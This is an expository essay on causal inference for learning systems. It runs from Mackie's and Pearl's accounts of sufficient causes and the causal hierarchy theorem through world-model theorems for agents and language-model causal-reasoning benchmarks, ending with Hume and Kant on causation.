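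This analysis describes which things occur together, so it has trouble separating causes from reliable signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the standard example of a cock that crows before every sunrise without causing it. The two balls pose the same problem, because "the blue ball comes out exactly when the red ball goes in" is true whether or not they ever touch. Mackie did not claim to have given the whole meaning of "cause". In *Probabilities of causation*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl attributes the problem to the logical notation, which cannot distinguish a stable mechanism from a pattern that happens to hold.

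### The probability of sufficiency

Pearl's alternative relies on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, defines the probability that X is sufficient for Y as

PS = P(Y(X=1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

where Y(X=1) is the value that Y would have had if X had been 1. The formula takes the cases in which neither the cause nor the effect occurred, and asks how often the effect would have occurred if the cause had.

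Suppose a fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, and the two are independent. In a room where nobody has struck a match, striking one would start a fire if there is oxygen, and there nearly always is, so the match's probability of sufficiency is close to 1. In a room without oxygen, letting some in would start a fire only if someone happened to be striking a match, so the oxygen's probability of sufficiency is close to 0. The two are equally necessary for the fire, but this difference in sufficiency helps explain why people name the match as its cause.

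In Mackie's terms, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that the rest of the combination, X, is already in place in cases where both the cause and the effect are absent. This makes sufficiency a matter of degree. It also describes a general tendency, which can differ from what happened on one occasion. In Pearl's example, a person fires at someone from 1,000 metres away and kills them. Such shots hardly ever hit, so firing one has a very low probability of sufficiency, although the victim would not have died without it.

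### Predicting without sufficient reason

A learner can look for sufficient causes without believing that every event has one. Mackie's formula treats the list of sufficient conditions as complete, which, as Mackie notes, presupposes that an event must have "sufficient reason to occur" if it occurs at all. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the regularity theory usually credited to Hume implies only that every *effect* has a sufficient cause, and leaves open whether every event is an effect.

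Prediction doesn't require the principle either. After a 0 in the golden mean process, the best possible forecast gives each symbol a probability of one half, and a learner can make that forecast without any view about why a particular symbol came up. The source might generate symbols from radioactive decay, whose timing has no sufficient cause on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, or it might read them from a hidden list fixed in advance. If the list has no pattern that the learner could find, the same forecasts are best for both sources, so training gives the learner no reason to prefer either explanation.

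Believing the principle could even do harm, if it kept a learner fitting rules to noise. But the principle can help as a habit of searching for patterns, because the same source never produces a 1 right after another 1, and that pattern is worth finding.

Causal models don't assume the principle either, although they can look as if they do. In a structural causal model, the kind Pearl uses, a deterministic function computes each variable from other variables and background factors U. All the randomness is in U, and the model gives only the probabilities of U's values, without explaining where those values come from.

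### Two models with the same observations

The two explanations of the balls can be written as two such models. Let U be the result of a fair coin flip in the machine, either 0 or 1. X is 1 if the red ball goes in, and Y is 1 if the blue ball comes out. In both models X = U, because the coin determines whether the machine launches the red ball. In model A, Y = X, because the red ball hits the blue one. In model B, Y = U, because the machine launches the blue ball as well.

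An intervention sets a variable from outside. The operation do(X = 1) replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the film, someone places the red ball behind the screen by hand, whatever the machine is doing.

| | Model A: Y = X | Model B: Y = U |
|---|---|---|
| Films in which both balls move | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Films in which neither moves | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 1 | 1 |
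| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 1 | 0 |

The last row is based on a film in which neither ball moved, so U was 0. If the red ball had gone in, the blue ball would have come out in model A but stayed where it was in model B, because Y depends only on U in model B. The row above has 1/2 for model B because the hand in that row acts on a random occasion, and the machine launches the blue ball on half of all occasions anyway.

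More films don't help, because a training program receives only the films, and the two models produce the same films with the same probabilities. If two networks begin with the same weights and get the same films in the same order, they end with the same weights, whichever model produced the films. They therefore give the same answer about do(X = 1), and at least one of them must be wrong. If both give the blue ball a probability of 3/4, as a compromise, each is wrong by 1/4.

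The predictive states are therefore the same too. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies such models, which agree on every history but differ under intervention, and measures how far one has to depart from the observations to tell them apart.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that passive data alone place no limits on the probability of sufficiency, and models A and B are at the two extremes. An experiment settles the matter here. The blue ball never comes out without the red one, so

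P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) = 1/2 + 1/2 × PS

The first half comes from occasions when the red ball would have gone in anyway. The second comes from occasions when it would not have, and on those the blue ball comes out with probability PS. PS is 1 if the blue ball always comes out when someone places the red ball by hand, and 0 if it comes out half the time.

Mistaking one kind of model for the other can be dangerous. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a symptom found only in people who have a natural resistance to the disease and usually survive even without the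 drug. Of the others, 30% would survive without it and none would survive with it. Among untreated patients who died, the drug would have saved about 2%, which is its probability of sufficiency for survival. A network trained on the hospital's records could predict survival as well as anyone can and still recommend the drug to everybody.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem excludes

Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions about a system into three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns which things occur together, as in P(Y given X). Doing concerns interventions, and imagining concerns counterfactuals such as the probability of sufficiency. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the next layer unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any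 smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

One could object to that phrase, as critics did to Wolpert's average over all labellings, because the world need not resemble a random draw. But for every causal model, there is another that gives the same observations and different results under some intervention, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) also proves. Because this result has no exceptions, it does not depend on how models are weighted.

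The proof generalises the two-ball example. If some variables in a model depend on each other, one can build a second model in which a single hidden factor sets all of them, with the same frequencies as before. Model B is built from model A in this way. If no variables depend on each other, one can add an influence that never shows up in the data. Suppose two hidden coins determine what happens to a patient. The patient takes a treatment if the coins match, and recovers if the first coin is heads. Treatment and recovery are then statistically independent. Now suppose the treatment would also cure patients whose first coin is tails and whose second is heads. Their coins don't match, so they never take it, and the records stay the same. Yet if doctors treated everybody, recovery would rise from 1/2 to 3/4.

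Experiments can also fail to show whether a cause is sufficient. Pearl's example is a game in which a player guesses the result of a fair coin toss. Every guess wins half the time, whether players choose their own guesses or an experimenter chooses for them. A player who guessed tails and lost can be certain that heads would have won, so the probability of sufficiency of guessing heads is 1. If the game were rigged so that a hidden coin decided who won regardless of the guess, all the observations and experiments would give the same results, but the probability of sufficiency would be 0. Ibeling and Icard prove that no statistical test, even on experimental data, can verify an assumption strong enough to let us calculate such counterfactual probabilities from experiments in general.

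The theorem therefore excludes any method that takes only observations and returns correct answers about interventions for every possible causal model. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns cases the learner hasn't seen, but this theorem applies even if the learner has unlimited films and knows every probability exactly. Lange and Kording (2025) accordingly say in *Causality in the human niche* that scale is not enough for learning causes. More records of smokers cannot by themselves rule out a trait that produces both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. Researchers need background knowledge or a different kind of data to do that.

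But Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible. It shows that assumptions have to come in somewhere.

### Assuming that there is no hidden common cause

The best-known assumption of this kind is causal sufficiency. Kori and Russo (2026) adopt it in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* for models that an agent could use to plan. If a common cause is missing from both the observations and the factors that the model infers from them, it may distort the model's conclusions about causes. The machine's coin in model B is such a cause, so a learner that assumes there is no such cause has ruled out model B before it sees any film.

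This can make the probability of sufficiency computable from passive data. Tian and Pearl show that if nothing confounds X and Y, meaning that no common cause or other outside link distorts their relation, and if X never prevents Y, then

PS = [P(Y=1 given X=1) − P(Y=1 given X=0)] / [1 − P(Y=1 given X=0)]

Suppose the blue ball comes out in 90% of films with the red ball and in 20% of films without it. Then PS is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. If the red ball might sometimes get in the blue ball's way, PS could be anywhere from 0.875 to 1 given the same data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges by using partial knowledge of which variables influence which. For the films from the coin-driven machine, the formula gives exactly 1. This is correct in model A, but the true value in model B is 0, and the films don't show which model is right.

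Filming the machine too, so that U is no longer hidden, would not replace the assumption. U, X and Y would be all 1 or all 0 in every film, which still fits both models. Because the machine fires exactly when the red ball goes in, the films don't show which of the two events the blue ball depends on. To separate the models, the learner needs films in which U and X differ. For example, if the machine fires but the red ball's launcher jams, the blue ball will stay put in model A and come out in model B.

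### When watching can be enough

A predictive learner does not need to be given the order of events, because it always predicts later frames from earlier ones. Time order rules out a third model that also fits the films, in which the blue ball's movement makes the red one go in. If we also assume that there is no hidden common cause, only model A remains. Without that assumption, model B remains as well, since the machine's coin toss comes before both movements.

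The shape of the noise can reveal the direction of a cause even without time stamps. Suppose that Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. What remains of Y after subtracting X is just N, which is unrelated to X. Now try it the other way round. The best straight-line guess of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves

X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2

If Y is 2, both X and N must be 1, and this remainder is 0. If Y is 0, the remainder can be anything from −1 to 1. The remainder therefore depends on Y, which would not happen if Y were the cause and the remainder were independent noise.

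With Gaussian noise of equal spread, X + N and X − N would be independent, for the same reason that the average position of two balls and the gap between them were, and the data would not reveal the direction of causation. Ibeling and Icard cite the general result that passive data determine every model with linear equations and independent, non-Gaussian noise. The independence condition excludes a hidden machine that drives both variables.

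Changes in the environment help if they affect the right part of the system. If the machine's coin becomes biased, both balls move more often in both models. But suppose that on windy days a draught, not the machine, determines whether the red ball rolls in. The blue ball will still follow the red one in model A, but will match it only by chance in model B. Lange and Kording list such accidents, which researchers call quasi-experiments, alongside deliberate interventions as data that can settle causal questions. The learner still has to assume that the draught doesn't push the blue ball directly.

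The most important exception for systems trained on human data is that the data may record other people's interventions, so a learner can observe an experiment without performing one. Suppose that in one film in 100, a visible hand puts the red ball in or leaves it out according to a separate coin toss. In model B, a learner that ignored the hand would give the blue ball a probability of 99.5% whenever it saw the red one, but the correct probability in the films with the hand is 50%. Ordinary training would therefore reward the learner for treating a placed ball differently from a launched one, and the forecast it learned for films where the hand places the red ball would be the correct probability of the blue ball under do(X = 1).

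This works because the hand acts at random. Kori and Russo give a more general condition. The outcome predicted from a recorded action matches the outcome of *setting* that action if people chose it at random, or if nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice and the outcome. Each action must also sometimes occur in each relevant situation. Otherwise, the prediction may not match the effect of setting the action. The hospital's records are full of deliberate actions, but if they leave out the symptom that guided the doctors, a learner will find that people who take the drug tend to live, which doesn't show that the drug helped them. Text includes reports of randomised trials, which can meet these conditions, as well as anecdotes, which often don't.

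### What a passive predictor can acquire

A predictor can learn from films without interventions which combinations of conditions the effect reliably follows, including combinations as complicated as Mackie's. If the push, the surface and the path happen to vary independently of everything else that matters, these regularities are also the causal facts, and the predictor's answers about interventions may all be correct. Even then, the theorem means that observations alone cannot establish that they are correct.

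When observation doesn't distinguish between the models, a learner can rely on its inductive bias. A learner that favoured collisions over hidden machines would choose model A, and on most real tables it would be right. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the general point that causal conclusions require causal assumptions, however elaborate the learning method. A learner could acquire such a bias from experience instead of from its designer. If earlier films showed hands placing many different balls on many different tables, it could learn that a ball hit by another usually moves, and apply this to a table where nobody has ever intervened. The evidence would still come from interventions, though on other tables.

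If none of the films contains anything that works like an intervention, a predictor cannot learn from them whether the red ball brings the blue one out or merely precedes it. Its architecture or bias might still happen to give it separate internal states for the two possibilities. But a network that represented only "the blue ball comes next" would make the same predictions with the same error, so training on those films would never favour the distinction.

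## Whether acting well requires a causal model

An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, can put the red ball behind the screen and see whether the blue one comes out. A passive predictor has to wait for a film in which a hand moves the red ball, and it may never receive one. The agent might still manage without a causal model by relying on habits, such as pushing harder whenever a ball stops short. But several theorems published since 2024 imply that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must contain a model of its world.

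### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued in a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way and not at random. Conant and Ashby count this fixed response as a model, although it could be the same for every state. By this standard, a raised rim that stops a ball from falling off a table is a model of the ball, even though the rim does the same thing wherever the ball is. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports a further criticism, that Conant and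 Ashby defined "model" and "good" too loosely.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a more careful version of the theorem: we can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them much as a Bayesian would. But those beliefs need not describe the real environment, and a simpler interpretation may make more sense, so the model may exist only in our description of the regulator.

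### Coping with interventions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result about causes in particular. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. The argument has five premises:

1. A causal model describes the environment, and its variables include every common cause, whether or not the agent observes them.
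2. The agent makes one decision, which doesn't change anything in the environment that affects its payoff.
3. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
4. The agent receives a description of any intervention that has taken place.
5. The agent's regret is at most δ under every intervention that sets, shifts or swaps a variable's values without regard to the other variables, and under every random mixture of such interventions.

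The conclusion is that for almost all such environments, anyone who knows the payoffs and the agent's decision in each case can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff. The reconstruction is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

The two balls show how an agent's decisions can reveal this information. Suppose the agent has to bet on whether the blue ball will come out. It wins 2 if it correctly bets that the ball will come out and 1 if it correctly bets that it won't, so it should bet on the ball coming out whenever the probability of that is above one third. Someone now puts the red ball in by hand with probability q and otherwise holds it back. If the red ball causes the blue one to come out, the blue ball comes out with probability q, and a perfect agent changes its bet at q = 1/3. If a hidden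 machine releases both balls, controlling the red ball by hand doesn't affect the blue one. The probability that the blue ball comes out stays at one half, so the agent always bets that it will.

The inference also works when the cause is probabilistic. If a placed red ball brings out the blue one with probability c, and nothing else does, the best bet changes at q = 1/(3c). An agent that switches at q = 1/2 must be treating c as 2/3, even if it never outputs a probability. Richens and Everitt's proof similarly uses the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes to recover causal links, even between variables that the agent can't observe.

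The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases. For example, a harder push might make a ball's stopping point more variable without changing the average. If only the average affects the payoff, the agent's decisions will never depend on how hard the push was.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a new treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so making good decisions depends on already knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low under these interventions.

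None of this conflicts with the causal hierarchy theorem, because Richens and Everitt assume the agent succeeds. Their theorem describes what a robust agent must contain, but does not establish whether any particular training will produce one.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

In Richens and colleagues' own theorem, the agent's goals vary instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and has at least two possible actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and these probabilities don't change over time. A world model here is an approximation of all of them.

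A goal-conditioned agent chooses its actions based on the history so far and the goal it is given. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can also allow a choice between sequences. For example, a robot may have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

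The main premise is that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with a probability of one half, a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 gives an estimate within about 0.07 of the true probability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could gives an estimate within the same margin if its goals have a depth of 1,001, so deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. However, when a transition is rare, the error can be large relative to its probability, so an imperfect agent needn't have learned about rare transitions.

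We can infer a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose it taps a ball, and each tap sends the ball past the screen with probability 0.7. Its goal is to tap the ball ten times and get either at most r successes or more than r, and its first action commits it to one of the two. It can't affect how often the taps succeed, so it should choose whichever result is more likely. "At most 6" has a probability of 0.35, so when r is 6 it chooses "more than 6". "At most 7" has a probability of 0.62, so when r is 7 it switches to "at most 7". From that switch alone, we can infer that the probability of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

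The theorem doesn't apply to agents with only one-step goals. To get a ball across in a single move, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It will prefer a strong push to a tap whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals puts no useful limit on what any individual probability could be. Similarly, in the row of five positions, a learner could forecast a single move without telling the middle positions apart.

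The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the main premise, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover a model, at least in an environment this small.

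### Chance, memory and hidden conditions

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half. An agent that chose between the two options by tossing a fair coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every goal of this kind, but its choices would give no information about the environment.

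Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the main premise further by limiting only the agent's average regret. Each task becomes a bet on whether some outcome will follow a sequence of actions. If the outcome has probability p, let m be the distance between p and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. As a fraction of the best possible success rate, its regret is

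δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If p is 0.9, an agent that always makes the wrong bet loses 89% of the success it could have had. If p is 0.51, it loses less than 4%. An agent with low regret must therefore get the clear cases right, but it can still be wrong about those close to a coin toss.

Nayebi applies the same reasoning to memory. Two films may end with the same view of a screen, but only one has a ball behind it. If the agent has to bet on what will appear when someone lifts the screen, the right bets are opposite, and an agent whose memory is the same in both cases must do badly in at least one. To bet well, the agent must therefore distinguish between predictive states, but only where some bet depends on the difference.

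Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. For example, two tables may look identical although one is slippery, so that a ball needs a tap on one and a strong push on the other. To do well on both, the agent must have something different in memory for each table by the time it has to push. But that memory doesn't necessarily contain enough information to reconstruct the table's full physics. To prove that the local transition probabilities can be decoded from memory, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that it contains enough information to predict success on an additional set of goals, each of which tests a one-step prediction.

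### Who supplies the tasks

The proofs use goals that people rarely give a robot, such as making sure that at most six of ten taps succeed. These goals test what an agent knows about probabilities, so it is less surprising that the probabilities can be recovered from a competent agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs only a small subset of the possible goals, but that subset still covers every transition. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and the method uses about n goals for each.

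Cifuentes reduces what the agent has to be able to do by using goals with only two alternatives, such as one success or several failures in a row. Suppose a perfect agent prefers one success to three failures in a row, but prefers two failures in a row to one success. The chance p of success must then satisfy

p ≥ (1 − p)³  and  p ≤ (1 − p)²

which puts it between about 0.32 and 0.38. With such goals the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than before. These tasks are simpler, but they still ask about each transition in turn.

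The choice of tasks matters most when the agent can't observe the state it is in. Cifuentes proves that a version of the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states. Only the agent's first move has to reflect which result is more likely, and it can act at random after that. It could achieve a goal without any sign that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing in every state could perform perfectly without any information about the world. In this setting, much of the structure that the theorem shows the agent to have comes from the terms used to state its goals.

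The agent's range of actions is another limit. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't determine causal relations between variables that change at the same time. Suppose the agent's only useful action is to start the machine that may or may not launch the balls, and both balls move within one time step. "The red ball hits the blue one" and "the machine launches both" then give the same transition probabilities, so the agent could achieve every goal as well as possible without telling them apart. If it could also place the red ball by hand, the transition probabilities would differ, and achieving its goals could depend on knowing which is true. Coping with a changed environment thus requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

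Nayebi shows that even a perfect table of what each action does generally doesn't determine counterfactuals. The probability of sufficiency is a counterfactual quantity, so it remains partly undetermined.

How general an agent must be therefore depends on which facts one wants to find in it. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that is robust to a few interventions may need only a few causal facts. The tasks have to come from a designer or from the agent's surroundings, and the theorems don't prove that an ordinary life or training set contains enough of them.

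### Whether the agent has the model

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. The theorem applies to any sufficiently competent agent, regardless of how it works inside. That includes a version of Blockhead that looks up the right action for every history and goal in a table. One could reconstruct every transition probability by querying this machine's choices, although no part of the table represents a probability.

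Still, the result is stronger than saying that we can *interpret* the agent as having a model. Richens and colleagues contrast it with theorems in decision theory that assign beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent enough. Such theorems can fit a world model even to an agent that acts at random. The 2025 theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities, so any agent that meets the theorem's premises must carry information about those probabilities.

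This establishes the first of the four grades of having a concept and something like the second, since the information can be decoded from the agent's behaviour, if not from its internal states. The third grade would require an internal state that represents the chance that a tap succeeds, and changing that state would have to change the agent's choices on every goal that depends on that chance. Changing an entry in the look-up table changes only one choice.

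Limited memory gives a learner a reason to prefer the shared state, just as it gives it a reason to group histories, but this preference is an inductive bias and doesn't follow from the theorem. Nayebi proves that the memories of two successful agents must match, apart from relabelling, but the proof also assumes that neither agent stores distinctions it doesn't need.

An agent could have a full list of transition probabilities and still lack the concept of a cause. The list could include a 0.7 probability that action 3 leads from state 7 to state 12, without separating the ball from the table or the push from the surface. The causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem is closer to the concept of a cause because it has separate variables with links between them. But the theorem assumes that the world is already divided into those variables.

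### Learning to experiment from records

If a causal model requires interventions, an agent might learn from records how to intervene, and then collect the missing evidence itself. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), using a system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. In each episode, the agent could first intervene on every variable, and then had to make a particular variable as large as possible.

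The agent learned only by imitating records of an expert that did this nearly perfectly. In those records, D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated. In the tests, D was one of E's causes, and in the hardest tests D was the best variable to change. The agent still got close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value or following correlations.

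In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, including in combinations that had never occurred in the records.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether the colour, shape or texture of objects determined the reward. In the four worked examples in the prompt, the answer was always one of two of these properties, and in the test it was the third. The model succeeded only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

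This was an early answer to the view that a system trained on passive data can learn only correlations. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the data in a scientific paper remain experimental even when someone reads the paper instead of doing the experiment. The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, since the agent had to intervene in each new system before it could use the causal links there. It had learned from the records how to find causes. The setup made this easier, because the expert's records showed a complete and successful experiment every time, and the network had one input for each variable, so it didn't have to discover what the variables were.

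### Do language models repeat what they have read?

A language model can say that smoking causes cancer because many people have written it. In 2023 Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots", meaning that they repeat causal statements from text without reasoning about causes. CLadder, a benchmark from the same year, can test this by describing a small causal system in words, including its causal links and some probabilities, and then asking a yes-or-no question about it. GPT-4 originally scored 62%, and current reasoning models regularly score over 90%.

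*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) changed only the names in these questions, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂. A model that reasons from the stated links should do equally well on both versions. The table gives the average percentage correct for five models with 3.8 to 14 billion weights.

| Type of question | Ordinary names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| What occurs together | 50.8 | 51.2 |
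| What an intervention would do | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| What would have happened otherwise | 56.0 | 53.4 |

Replacing the names with made-up words removed most of the advantage over guessing on questions about interventions. Scores fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on questions about smoking, but rose by 8.8 on questions about water, where people have weaker expectations. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average. When the original names were already made-up words, replacing them made almost no difference.

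This is fairly good evidence that these models relied on familiar words, though the unchanged score in the first row means little because the models were already guessing. All the models had public weights and had to answer without first reasoning in words, so the results don't show what a current reasoning model can do.

The high scores of such models may also reflect clues in the questions rather than causal reasoning. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and found such clues in many of them. For instance, comparing the first two probabilities in a question nearly always showed whether a treatment increased the chance of recovery, whatever the causal links were. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 87% using only surface features of the text. Four small language models scored between 52% and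 64% without training on the benchmark, and at least 94% after training on 16,000 labelled examples.

When Clarke and colleagues then removed the description of the causal links and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed one or all of the key probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed a model's accuracy from 100% to about 0%.

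These results show that a high CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning. They are less conclusive about how the models answer intact questions, because a good reasoner with missing information would also use whatever clues remained. As further evidence, Clarke and colleagues note that leading models scored only 48.6% to 52.2% on CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning. But the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% there, so CounterBench seems to share some of CLadder's surface patterns, and neither benchmark can settle whether the models reason causally.

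*METER* (2026) tries to stop models from answering from memory by removing questions they can answer without the accompanying text. It found that irrelevant details distracted models when they had to identify causes, and that models often failed to stick to the text when answering questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

### Finding mechanisms that nobody has described

A language model can less easily repeat what others have written when the causal system is new. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a random causal model for each test and presents it as the physics of an imaginary crystal. The language model sees earlier measurements, can adjust some properties of one crystal, and must then predict the resonance frequency of another. It must also write down which properties affect which.

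With a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time for systems of six variables from observations alone. But the causal links it stated scored only 0.47 on F₁, which combines the share of stated links that are real with the share of real links that are stated. A perfect score is 1. When the model could also intervene, its F₁ score rose to 0.80, but its predictions fell to 80% correct.

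One would expect that gap from the theorems. The final question gives the model every property of the second crystal except its frequency, so the model can predict well with only the equation for the frequency, without knowing how the other properties affect one another. With seven variables, the same model's predictions were correct 64% of the time.

The models also tended to stop too soon. Successful and failed runs both left about half of the permitted interventions unused, and the failed ones ended with hypotheses that contradicted the model's own data. Adding a step in which the model checked its hypothesis against the data raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. These failures seem to be due at least partly to poor method, and more capable models have come out since. *Openhagen Worlds* (November 2026) sets a similar task in which the variables' names carry no information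 and there may be an unobserved common cause. The agent has at most four interventions to find the direct causes.

A test from developmental psychology directly examines reasoning about sufficient causes. A machine lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. Under a disjunctive rule any one blicket is enough, while under a conjunctive rule it takes two together, so each is only part of a sufficient condition, like Mackie's short circuit. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), people and six language models, including GPT-5, worked with machines of both kinds and chose which objects to test and when to stop.

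According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2022 study found that language models couldn't infer how such a machine works from observations alone. By 2025, language-model agents reliably found disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. Human adults are also biased towards disjunctive rules, whereas young children explore more evenly. An agent with this bias may never see the evidence against it, because a conjunctive machine stays dark when the agent tests only one object at a time.

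## Must the ideas of object and cause be built in?

Anyone who tries objects on a blicket machine already assumes that something makes it light up. Hume and Kant disagreed about where that assumption comes from, and researchers have since built learners that bear on the dispute. One is programmed with lasting objects and causal rules, while another starts with less and learns part of what a cause is from examples.

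### Hume's habit

Hume held that we copy every idea from some earlier impression, meaning a sensation or a feeling. In his *Enquiry* of 1748, which Hume Texts Online reproduces, he looks for the impression behind the idea that a cause makes its effect happen. When one billiard ball strikes another and the other moves, we see one event follow another but nothing that ties them together, however closely we watch. Seeing more collisions doesn't reveal a tie, because each looks like the last, but it does change the observer. After enough collisions, the mind passes by habit from seeing the first ball move to expecting the second to move, and it feels this transition. According to Hume, we copy the idea that a cause makes its effect happen from that feeling.

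Hume then defines a cause in two ways. It is an object followed by another, where all objects like the first are followed by objects like the second. Or it is an object followed by another, where the appearance of the first always brings the second to mind. Under the regularity definition, a cause is *sufficient* for its effect. Hume restates this "in other words" as the claim that without the first object the second would never have existed. But that would make the cause *necessary*, and a sufficient cause need not be necessary, since another sufficient cause, like the oil stove in Mackie's example, might have produced the same effect.

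Hume's definition of cause by expectation nearly describes a trained predictor. A network that raises the probability of the blue ball when it receives a frame with the red one has the habit Hume describes. It may still lack the idea of cause, because on Hume's account that idea comes from an impression of the habit at work. The nearest equivalent in a network would be an internal state that registers the step from one prediction to the next and is available to other parts of the network. Training a network to predict the next frame doesn't obviously reward such a state. A network with only the habit also can't tell whether the red ball hits the blue one or a machine launches both.

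Hume also considered whether the idea comes from the effort we feel when we push against something. He rejected this because we attribute power to things that make no effort, and because we learn only from experience what an effort will achieve.

### Kant's reply

Kant agreed with Hume that we never perceive the connection between cause and effect, and that the mind contributes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008) explains why Kant thought habit could not supply that connection. In his view, calling something a cause means that its effect must follow, without exception. Experience shows at most that nobody has met an exception so far, and habit adds only a feeling in the observer.

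Kant compares two judgements about a stone in the sun. "Whenever the sun shines on the stone, it gets warm" describes a regularity in what someone has perceived. "The sun warms the stone" means that the warmth follows from the sunlight, and that this holds for everybody. For Kant, the second judgement differs from the first because the understanding has added the concept of cause to the perceptions.

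Hume could simply reply that we have no right to the stronger judgement. So Kant needed to show that we can't do without it, and he tried to do this in a part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* called the Second Analogy. One way to reconstruct the argument is this:

1. Perceptions come one after another, whether or not anything is changing. A person looking over a house sees the roof and then the door, and a person watching a boat drift sees it upstream and then downstream.
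2. We can still tell that the roof and the door exist at the same time, while the boat's two positions do not. To experience an objective order is to draw distinctions of this kind.
3. The mere sequence of perceptions doesn't contain the distinction, and we can't compare it with time itself, because we don't perceive time itself.
4. We therefore have to think of the boat's positions as following a rule, so that given what came before, the later position had to come next.
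5. To think this is to apply the concept of cause.
6. So nobody experiences an objective order of events without already applying the concept of cause, and nobody can derive the concept from that experience.

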